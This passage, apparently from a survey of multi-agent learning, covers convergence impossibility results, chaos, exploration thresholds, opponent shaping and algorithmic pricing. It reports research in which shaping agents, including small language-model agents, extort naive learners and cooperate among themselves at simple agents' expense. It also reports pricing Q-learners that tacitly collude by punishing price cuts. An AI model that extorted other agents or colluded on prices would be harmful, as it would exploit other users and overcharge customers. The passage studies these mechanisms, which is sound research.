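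One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples is a game due to James Jordan, in which three players in a ring each choose between two options and earn a point for choosing differently from the next player. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal odds. Suppose an uncoupled rule, under which no player's adjustments depend on the others' payoffs, always reached the equilibrium. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that in equilibrium player 1 picks its first option 52% of the time and the other two still pick theirs 50% of the time, the rule must come to rest at that new point. Player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so it must also stand still at 52%, 50%, 50% in the original game. Player 1 therefore doesn't correct its own deviation from 50% when the other two are at 50%, and by the same reasoning neither do the others. Every diagonal entry of the Jacobian at the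 original equilibrium is then zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as Hart and Mas-Colell require of a stable resting point.

This argument does not assume that the agents are greedy, short-sighted or rational. The obstacle is that they lack information about one another's payoffs. In zero-sum and potential games, an agent can infer something about the others' payoffs from its own, and some uncoupled rules converge. Other uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria in general games. Randomness also helps, as Hart and Mas-Colell later showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. Agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be sure of reaching an equilibrium in which no agent randomises its choices, if the game has one.

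*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) presents a game in which even agents that know everyone's payoffs cannot do better, if the rule they follow is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

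Six of the nine cells are Nash equilibria. Changing one player's action at a time leads from top-left to top-right, centre-right, centre-middle, bottom-middle, bottom-left and back to top-left. Every mixture of two neighbouring cells in this sequence is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed ring. The space of all possible strategies has no hole, like a filled disc. Learning therefore cannot carry every starting point smoothly downhill to the ring, because the whole space would have to flow into a narrow band around the ring, and a continuous flow cannot create the hole in the middle of that band.

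The theorem's requirement that agents at an equilibrium stay there is hard to dispute, but its definition of convergence is more debatable. The definition requires a function that assigns each state a height, which must fall along every path outside the equilibria and stay constant across each connected set of them. Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam each suggested a flow that the theorem does not cover, in which agents move from one side of the ring of equilibria straight across to the other. Every path ends at an equilibrium, but no such function exists because each path begins and ends on the ring, where the height must be constant. The definition sensibly excludes this flow, because tiny errors could push the agents around the ring and across it again without end.

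The game is also degenerate, meaning that a small change in its payoffs would break up the ring. For any non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge. It computes one equilibrium in advance and moves the players straight toward it, slowing down as they have less to gain by deviating. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute that equilibrium in general. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, also describes a family of games in which no rule converges even to approximate equilibria, where no player could gain more than about 0.09 by deviating on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. This result still holds after small changes in payoffs, but it needs the stronger assumption that agents stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

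Chain recurrent states replace the Nash equilibrium as a general prediction. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it by following its own motion plus arbitrarily small jumps. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) explains that a theorem by Charles Conley implies every such system converges to connected groups of these states. This prediction always holds, but it can be uninformative. In matching pennies without exploration, for example, every state is chain recurrent, so the theorem rules out none of them.

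### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

A system is chaotic if it stays within bounds but nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different paths. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast the paths separate. A small initial gap changes roughly in proportion to e^(λt), so a positive λ in a bounded system is the usual sign of chaos. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies with exploration, λ is −T and gaps close. For the loops that occur without exploration, λ is zero.

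The Lyapunov exponent, λ, limits how far ahead an analyst can forecast the agents' behavior. Suppose λ is 0.1, the analyst knows the agents' probabilities to within 0.001, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 0.1. The forecast then lasts ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 units of time. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it to about 115 units, two and a half times as long. The analyst may still be able to predict long-run averages beyond that time.

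Learning can be chaotic with only two agents. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed this in 2002 with a modified rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives each player a small bonus or penalty instead of nothing. In the zero-sum version of their game, where one player's bonus is the other's penalty, the theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues applies, so each path repeatedly returns close to its starting point, although nobody can forecast where it will be in the meantime. On average, the players lose nothing from the chaos.

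To find out how often learning settles, cycles or becomes chaotic, Galla and Farmer (2013) drew the payoffs of two-player games at random, with many actions for each player, and let the players learn. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) summarise the results in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Players with short memories and strongly opposed payoffs reached a single fixed point. Players with long memories and less opposed payoffs went into limit cycles or chaos. When players had long memories and aligned payoffs, there were many stable fixed points, and the starting point determined which one they reached.

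Sanders and colleagues extended the experiment to more players. Their learners resemble Q-learners, with a memory-loss rate α and an intensity of choice β, which sets how strongly a player favours actions with a good record. In the continuous-time version, the ratio α/β acts as the temperature. The examples below all have three players, 20 actions each, β = 0.05 and moderately opposed payoffs.

| Memory loss α | Ratio α/β | Long-run behaviour |
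|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Fixed point, reached quickly |
| 0.038 | 0.76 | Limit cycle |
| 0.037 | 0.74 | Chaos in few dimensions |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | Chaos in many dimensions |

In the last case, the probability of a single action could vary over time by a factor of 10²⁰. In another run, with weakly aligned payoffs, the players behaved erratically for a long time and then suddenly settled, so someone observing only briefly could have misclassified the system. Large games are hard to simulate because ten players with ten actions each need a hundred billion random payoffs. For large numbers of players, Sanders and colleagues therefore used an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of actions goes to infinity. It suggests that the range of settings with a single stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as players are added.

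This evidence is about typical games only in the sense of randomly generated ones. A market or a work schedule has more structure than a table of random numbers, and few systems make every agent's payoff depend on the exact combination of everyone's actions.

Chaotic learning can leave agents worse off on average than they would be at equilibrium, which did not happen to the rock-paper-scissors players. The 2025 paper *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes this among agents that have strongly aligned interests and learn with fixed step sizes. They do worse because they keep miscoordinating and using shared resources badly.

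Suppose a large crowd of identical route-planning programs replaces the two firms in the bridge and tunnel example. If a share p takes the bridge, the trip takes 10 + 10p minutes by bridge and 25 − 10p by tunnel. The two times are equal, at 17.5 minutes, when p is 75%. Each morning, every program raises its log-odds of taking the bridge by h for each minute that the bridge would have saved the day before. Near equilibrium, each morning's update multiplies the deviation from 75% by 1 − 3.75h, so the crowd settles if h is below about 0.53. At h = 1, if 70% take the bridge on the first morning, the shares on the next six are 86%, 39%, 99.9%, 85%, 44% and 99.7%. The average trip over those six mornings takes 18.8 minutes, compared with 17.5 at equilibrium. This is still a potential game, and programs that learned more slowly would have reached the equilibrium.

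### How much exploration is enough

Exploration can restore stability. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras proved in an earlier paper that Q-learning converges to a single quantal response equilibrium in any game if all agents explore enough, but the amount of exploration their condition requires grows with the number of agents.

That condition treats every agent as if it interacted with every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, considered networks in which each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours and adds up the rewards. Learning converges if every agent's temperature satisfies

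T > ½ × σ × (the largest number of neighbours any agent has)

Here σ measures how far the payoffs on a link are from cancelling out. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, σ is zero and learning settles at any positive temperature. The total number of agents does not appear in the condition. In a ring, for example, each agent has two neighbours however large the ring is.

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) tested this by simulation in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*. One of their games has σ = 2 and is a variant of one that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail to converge. For 15 agents, the formula requires a temperature above 2 in a ring and above 14 in a fully connected network. In the simulations, the lowest temperature at which learning settled stayed flat as the ring grew, but rose in proportion to the number of agents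 in the fully connected network.

The contrast arises partly because rewards in these games are summed over neighbours. An agent with 14 neighbours therefore faces stakes up to seven times as large as an agent with two, and a temperature seven times as high makes its choices no more random relative to those stakes. If each agent received the average over its neighbours instead, the required temperature would not grow with the number of links.

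The formula gives a sufficient condition, so learning may well settle at lower temperatures. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, estimated where stability ends in typical games. They drew 50 random games for each combination of settings, gave each agent 50 actions and ran Q-learning for 75,000 steps. Agents with closely opposed payoffs needed less exploration to settle than agents with unrelated payoffs. The amount needed again depended on the number of neighbours but not on the number of agents. They caution that a run that has not settled may be on a limit cycle or converging slowly, and is not necessarily chaotic.

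Agents that reach stability in this way settle at a quantal response equilibrium, where they still sometimes choose actions they rate as worse. If an agent at T = 2 plays one of its two actions 90% of the time, the softmax rule implies that this action earns 4.4 points more than the other. The agent would gain 0.44 points a round by always playing it.

### Sudden jumps that do not reverse

Changing the exploration rate can also move agents from one equilibrium to another. Leonardos and Piliouras studied this in 2022 with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps in systems that change gradually. In the stag hunt described earlier, for example, agents can switch equilibria if the temperature slowly rises past the bifurcation at about 0.73 and then falls again.

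| Stage | Temperature | Share of stag hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Start, mostly hare | 0.5 | 2% |
| After raising | 0.8 | 97% |
| After lowering again | 0.5 | 99.7% |

The temperature returns to its starting value, but the behaviour is almost the opposite of what it was at the start. This is hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on the past values of a setting as well as its present value. An operator who briefly raises the exploration rate of a group of agents, perhaps during a test, cannot count on restoring the old behaviour by restoring the old setting. Here the change benefited the hunters, but in another game it could leave the agents worse off.

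### Bidding programs and a guarantee that fails

Second-price auctions show how non-convergence can do harm in practice. Truthful bidding is the best policy there for a bidder that maximises value minus price, so when all bidders have this goal, the item should go to whoever values it most. An automatic bidding program may instead be instructed to win as many advertisements as possible without spending more than their total value. Such a program can set its bids by multiplying each value by a number m, raising m while it has money to spare and lowering it when it overspends.

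Truthful bids leave money to spare, because a winner pays less than it bid, so m rises above 1. Whether it then settles depends on the other programs. Suppose A, B and C each usually win their own audience. B is the runner-up for A's audience, C for B's and A for C's, so each program's price depends on the bid of one other. Write a, b and c for small deviations of their multipliers from the resting point. Raising its own m costs a program d, because the extra advertisements it wins are overpriced. A rise in the runner-up's m costs it k. Then

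a′ = −da − kb

b′ = −db − kc

c′ = −dc − ka

The eigenvalues are −d − k and −d + k/2 ± 0.87k i. If k is more than twice d, the last two have positive real parts and the bids swing more and more widely around the resting point. When A raises its bids, C pays more and cuts back, which makes B's advertisements cheaper. B then raises its bids, and A cuts back. Without the term d, this is the pattern of Jordan's three-player ring.

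When two programs set each other's prices, the eigenvalues are −d + k and −d − k. If k exceeds d, one program's bids climb while the other's fall, and the first small disturbance determines which program's bids end up high.

These equations hold only near the resting point and for an invented market. But Paes Leme and colleagues reported in 2024 that instability also arises in more careful models of automatic bidding. Even though the auction's rules work as written and every program follows its instructions, the platform can't infer advertisers' values from their bids or assume that the advertiser with the highest value wins.

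### What carries over to language-model agents

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no cases of chaos in leading AI systems, and none of the theorems above directly describes a language model. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and Milionis and colleagues state that their impossibility result does not cover random dynamics. A language model's temperature setting also cannot be used as T in the Q-learning formulas, because it controls the choice of the next piece of text, not the choice between known actions.

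Hart and Mas-Colell's result may be more relevant because it depends on what agents know about one another. Language-model agents can ask about each other's goals, which bots that only see prices cannot do. If the agents answer truthfully, their adjustments are no longer uncoupled and the result no longer applies. But agents with competing owners have reasons to withhold or misstate their goals, in which case it would still apply.

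The crowd on the bridge seems a closer parallel. Copies of one model with similar instructions are likely to react similarly to the same news, and if they all react at once, they can overshoot together even though nobody has trained them to. This is an inference from the small model, and confirming it would take an experiment with real agents.

Chaos would be harder to establish. An experimenter could run a group of agents twice, with one word changed at the start of the second run, and see how fast the conversations diverge. This would first require a way to measure the distance between two conversations. Randomness in word choice also makes runs with identical starting text diverge, so the experimenter would have to remove that randomness or compare how fast conversations diverge with and without the changed word.

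## Agents that steer how others learn

The learners described so far adjust to what other agents currently do, but do not account for how their own behaviour changes what those agents learn. An agent that does can steer the others by acting to influence how they learn, not only what they do now. This is called opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a partner and both may gain.

Suppose agent B plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma all day and updates its policy each evening on the day's results. Agent A can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so that B earns more by cooperating. A gives up some points today to change how B plays on later days.

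A best response takes B's policy as given. If B's moves do not depend on A's, A's best response is to always defect, and B's next update then moves it towards defection. Threats are closer to shaping. Grim trigger deters defection within one game, and it can work on an agent whose policy never changes, provided that policy already takes the punishment into account. Shaping works by influencing how B updates its policy, which may happen after the game is over. Instruction, such as a message asking B to cooperate, works only if B understands and accepts it. Shaping needs no message, but B must be learning from rewards that depend on the shaper's actions. A shaper is also a player in the game, unlike a designer or regulator who changes the rules.

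### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a shaping method known as LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable numbers in two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the total rewards the agents can expect. Both rewards depend on both policies. A naive learner takes a step of size δ in the direction that raises its own reward:

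change in θ₁ = δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁

The symbol ∂V₁/∂θ₁ stands for the rate at which V₁ changes with θ₁ while θ₂ stays the same. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, its next step will be

Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

A LOLA agent maximises the reward it will get after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps this is roughly

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Agent 1 can influence Δθ₂, because agent 2's gradient depends on what agent 1 does. Differentiating Δθ₂ with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

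change in θ₁ = δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes its policy, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how far agent 1 can redirect agent 2's learning. The full derivative also has a term for the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂. An agent that only predicted the other's next step and responded to it would use this term instead of the shaping term. Foerster and colleagues left the extra term out to focus on shaping.

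In matching pennies, let a and b again be the distances of the two players' heads probabilities from one half. The matcher's expected reward is 4ab and the mismatcher's is −4ab. Naive gradient learners move at rates 4b and −4a, so they circle forever. The shaping term is −16ηa for the matcher and −16ηb for the mismatcher, which gives

a′ = 4b − 16ηa

b′ = −4a − 16ηb

These equations have the same form as those for players that explore, and the pair spirals in to 50/50. The more the matcher leans towards heads, the more the mismatcher will exploit this in its next update, and the shaping term accounts for that loss in advance. Foerster and colleagues ran the repeated game 50 times with agents that remembered the last round. LOLA pairs ended at the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, and naive pairs never did.

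In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping helps only agents that have a memory. Without one, agent 2 loses 1 + x by cooperating instead of defecting when agent 1 cooperates with probability x. Agent 1 can weaken the temptation to defect only by cooperating less, so the shaping term pushes it further towards defection. Suppose instead that agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying agent 2's last move. If agent 2 cooperates at random with probability y, its long-run average payoff is 1 + 3y − y², which increases with y from 1 at y = 0 to 3 at y = 1. Copying makes agent 2's gradient favour cooperation, and the shaping term rewards agent 1 for that.

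Foerster and colleagues used a game in which each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got −3. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it scored −1.28 and the learner −1.54, so both did better than naive learners did when paired with each other.

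LOLA falls outside Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem because its update uses the other agent's payoffs. Its weakness is that the agent has to know the other's rewards, policy and learning rule. In the Coin Game, two players on a small grid earn a point for any coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. LOLA agents with access to each other's networks picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to estimate the other's policy from its moves. LOLA's update also includes a second derivative, which is very noisy when estimated from sampled play, and it accounts for only one learning step by the other agent.

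When two LOLA agents play each other, each also wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses a point to the other, and if they crash, they each lose 100. LOLA agents go straight to make the other swerve, which works against most learners. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA agents averaged −85.96 against each other.

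### Learning to shape by watching others learn

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, treats the other agent's learning as part of the environment. It plays a meta-game in which each move is a whole episode of the original game. At each move, M-FOS chooses its policy for the next episode, the two agents play that episode, and the opponent updates by its own rule. M-FOS updates its own parameters only after a long run of episodes, 100 in the matrix games, to raise its total reward over the whole run. It can therefore learn to give up reward in episode 5 for a larger gain in episode 50. The method needs no second derivatives and no model of the opponent's learning rule, though in the matrix games M-FOS could see the policy its opponent had just played.

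The table gives average scores per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as for LOLA.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably. It then alternated between defecting and cooperating just enough to keep the learner from abandoning cooperation. The learner ended with a score below −2, the worst it could have done by always defecting, because each update moved it only part of the way to its best response, and M-FOS changed its policy again before the learner reached it.

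The result against LOLA is less certain. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score. The figures in the table come from a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidate networks. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the two agents scored almost the same (−1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA).

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified the design. Its agent, Shaper, is a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from step to step and from one episode to the next. The memory therefore records both what the opponent just did and how its behaviour has changed over several updates. To test the longer memory, Khan and colleagues stopped the opponent from learning after two episodes. Shaper switched to the best reply to the frozen policy and averaged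 −0.8 a round. A version whose memory they wiped between episodes did not adapt and averaged −1.25.

Being shaped can help or hurt the learner, depending on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Shaper scored −0.1 a round and its naive opponent −2.8. In a grid-world version, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they hold sets their odds of cooperating when they meet. Shaper scored 22.4 an episode in this version and the naive learner 21.5, while two naive learners playing each other scored about 5.6 each. Shaper took most of the "defect" tokens early in training, which let the learner discover that cooperating scored well. In the Coin Game, however, some of the apparent shaping was only speed, because an experienced agent could take every coin before a beginner reached one, leaving the beginner nothing to learn from.

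### How extortion works

M-FOS's treatment of naive learners resembles a strategy that mathematicians had already described. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the last round can fix the ratio in which the two players share their gains, whatever the other one does. With the earlier payoffs, where mutual cooperation pays 3 points and mutual defection 1, an extorter can enforce

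own average − 1 = 3 × (other's average − 1)

For every point the other player earns above the mutual-defection payoff, the extorter earns three.

Over a long game, a player's cooperation rate is the same whether one counts "this round" or "the next round". The extorter's probability of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it cooperated in this one, therefore averages zero. The extorter chooses its probabilities so that, after each outcome, this difference is a fixed small multiple of (own points − 1) − 3 × (other's points − 1). That expression must then also average zero, which is the relation the extorter wants. With a multiple of 1/26, the strategy is as follows.

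| Last round (extorter, other) | (own − 1) − 3 × (other − 1) | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Cooperate, defect | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Defect, cooperate | 7 | 7/26 = 27% |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0% |

If the other player always defects, both end up with 1 point a round. If it cooperates at random half the time, it averages 1.52 and the extorter 2.56. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extorter 3.73, which is more than the extorter would get from mutual cooperation. The other player does best by always cooperating, and a learner that follows its own reward will drift toward that strategy.

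Extortion can also work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games between human subjects and computer players. When the games were long and the subjects knew they faced a computer, extortionate computer players earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate ones earned more than mutual cooperation pays.

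Extorters do badly against each other. Once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again, and each earns 1 point per round. Such weaknesses matter in a population, and *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that any advantage these strategies gain is short-lived once rivals evolve.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

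Pairs of shaping agents often learn to cooperate, which is surprising if two fixed extorters end in permanent defection. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* with a three-premise argument, and they tested each premise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Their starting point is that a naive learner can be extorted. They trained agents to maximise their reward over many of a naive learner's updates, as M-FOS does. Even agents that started out always defecting found policies much like Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, which suggests that extortion earns more reward than defection against a learner.

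The next premise is that two extorters push each other towards cooperation, provided both keep learning. The algebra of extortion suggests why. If B enforces the relation above, A's gain over 1 point is always a quarter of the pair's joint gain over 2 points. Any change that raises A's reward must therefore raise the total, which is highest when both cooperate. Mutual defection yields a total of 2 points and every other outcome yields at least 5, so A gains by moving away from mutual defection. The same holds for B. This reasoning covers only the first learning steps, because each update also changes the policy that created the pressure. The evidence for later steps comes from simulation. When Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other, the agents' policies became cooperative.

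The last premise is that a mixed population creates both pressures. Naive learners make extortion worth learning, which moves agents out of mutual defection, and shaping agents push one another from extortion to cooperation. In a pool of only shaping agents, all stayed in mutual defection. They no longer saw anyone learn during a run of episodes, so their experience did not show that defecting now would change how the others behaved later.

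The argument also accounts for LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models the other LOLA agent as a naive learner that starts from the other's actual policy. With few look-ahead steps, this simulated learner still behaves much like the other shaper, so both pressures are present. With many steps, it moves far from its starting point, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents with few look-ahead steps cooperated, while those with many tried to extort each other and scored poorly. So LOLA's short horizon, which looks like a defect, is part of why it cooperates.

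These tests used exact gradients, which are available only in very simple games. Meulemans and colleagues also trained recurrent networks in a mixed pool, using sampled play instead and without telling the networks whom they faced. The networks cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners. The same networks ended up defecting when trained with M-FOS's update rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode and too little to the effect on later ones.

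### Learners that adapt within an episode

All these designs assign agents in advance to be either fast learners or slow shapers. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are sequence models, networks that choose each action after reading the whole history of the episode. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. An episode lasts 100 rounds, and the agent has to work out what kind of opponent it faces from the other's moves.

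Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under two learning methods, one of them a standard algorithm in which each agent maximises its own reward. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the training setup at a time. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting against each other, and so did agents that were told at the start who their opponent was.

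Both results fit the argument about extortion. An agent that faces many unknown opponents has to learn to identify each one and move to a best response within the episode. This in-context learning takes the place of the naive learner's weight updates and leaves the agent open to extortion. An agent that knows its opponent from the start can choose its reply at once, so it never learns to adapt in a way that an extorter can exploit.

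Weis and colleagues also tested each link separately. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only, froze its weights, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt. When they trained two such extorters against each other, both became more cooperative, within episodes through in-context learning and across episodes through weight updates. Each agent thus acts as a naive learner within episodes and as a shaper of the other's learning across episodes.

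The diversity in this experiment came from strategies drawn uniformly at random, which are easy to generate but a poor sample of what a deployed agent would meet. A pool of near-copies of one model might supply much less of the variety that the mechanism needs, and a pool of real products might supply a different kind.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models can shape one another's learning. Their agents were copies of gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games. One agent, the naive learner, saw the last round and updated its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after the whole trial, to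 raise its total reward. This method is called ShapeLLM. After training, each pair played 100 evaluation games.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, every run without a shaper ended with one agent going straight and the other swerving, and the winner varied between runs. The shaper went straight early in training and won nearly every time. In the stag hunt, two naive learners both settled for hares in 90% of runs, but a shaper and its partner hunted stags every time. Their interests coincided in this game, so the shaper led the pair to the better equilibrium.

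In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while and then slowly cooperated less. It ended with between 3.95 and 3.99 points whether the learner began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive learner a summary of the episode so far was not enough for it to learn to shape.

These scores go beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, and they show how weak the victims were. Always defecting earns at least 1 point a round in this prisoner's dilemma, but the learner earned 0.10. In matching pennies, tossing a coin guarantees an average of zero, but the learner lost almost every round. The prisoner's dilemma learner probably did so badly because a policy that nearly always cooperates gathers almost no evidence about what defecting would earn, though Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this explanation. More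 exploration, or a check against what a safe fixed strategy would earn, might have prevented much of the exploitation.

### How far the argument reaches

Every experiment above that ended in cooperation had two players at a time. If a naive learner draws only 1% of its experience from a shaper, the shaping term in the LOLA update shrinks about a hundredfold. A shaper may still affect a market with a few large players, but steering a model trained on millions of conversations would be much harder unless many copies of the shaper acted alike.

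An agent's influence also depends on how its partner learns. Most language models' weights stay fixed in deployment, so a ShapeLLM agent could shape them only through interaction data that the developer later trains on. An agent can influence in-context adaptation immediately, but Weis and colleagues showed this with small networks they had trained on the prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model, restricted it to single-token moves, and say that larger models and free conversation could change the results in either direction. An agent that can talk could announce a threat to its partner, or tell the partner that someone was extorting it.

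Designers could build agents that resist extortion. Lu and colleagues note that an agent aware that its opponent can also change could refuse the unfair terms and punish the extorter until it offered better ones. This would protect the agent, but it would also remove the vulnerability that led to cooperation in the mixed pools. Whether agents that refuse to be extorted would cooperate in some other way is an open question.

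Even when the mechanism works as described, the agents cooperate selectively. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners in the same pool, although they saw no label distinguishing the two. In a market with advanced and simple agents, the same training could lead the advanced agents to cooperate with one another at the simple agents' expense. The owners of the simple agents might not notice, because an extorted learner can still earn more than it would from mutual defection. In Clean Up, a game in which two players share a river that someone has to clean, the naive agents did more than their share of the cleaning but earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods.

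## Tacit collusion between pricing agents

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, because each expects to lose more from the others' response to a price cut than it would gain from the cut. Prices can also be high by mistake, because a seller's software has not learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Customers overpay in both cases, but only mistakes are likely to go away as the software improves. Much of the research on pricing agents since 2020 is a dispute over whether the experiments show collusion or mistakes.

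### What undercutting earns and costs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the small market that many later studies reuse. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. If the firms met only once, both would charge 1.473 in the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925 and earn 0.338 on each product.

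Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price. Either could raise its profit by 0.074, to 0.412, for one period by cutting its price to about 1.66. If both then charge the Nash price for one period before returning to the monopoly price, the firm that undercut loses 0.115 in that period. At a discount factor of 0.95, a firm counts next period's profit at 95% of its value today, so the loss is worth 0.109 now and the cut does not pay. If both firms instead charged the Nash price forever after, undercutting would pay only at discount factors below about 0.39.

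### The forced-deviation test

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learner and a choice of 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. The learner's state is the pair of prices from the last period, so there are 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. In each period the learner picks a price, receives its profit as reward and updates one Q-value by the rule given earlier, except that it first adds 0.95 times the best Q-value in the new state to the profit. The added term lets the update reflect how today's price affects later profits through the rival's reaction.

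In the main setting the learning rate α is 0.15, and the exploration rate starts at 100% and falls to about 2% after a million periods. A session ends once neither learner's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured the result as

profit gain = (profit earned − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The average gain was 85%, or about 0.32 per firm and period. It ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

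High profits could still come from poor learning rather than collusion, so Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where threats of punishment were ineffective or impossible. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered less, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for up to 12 points of that. Learners with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, also made only modest gains.

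The forced-deviation test made one agent in a settled pair cut its price to the short-run best reply for a single period, then let it return to its learned policy. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices climbed back to their old level, mostly within five to seven periods. If both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54, however deep the forced cut was. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the deviating agent's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average.

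After small price cuts, both prices fell further before they recovered. Calvano and colleagues thought this was hard to explain if the prices were just drifting back to their resting point. But a fixed table of reactions to 225 states can move prices along almost any path back, so the further fall is weaker evidence of punishment than the losses are.

### High prices without threats

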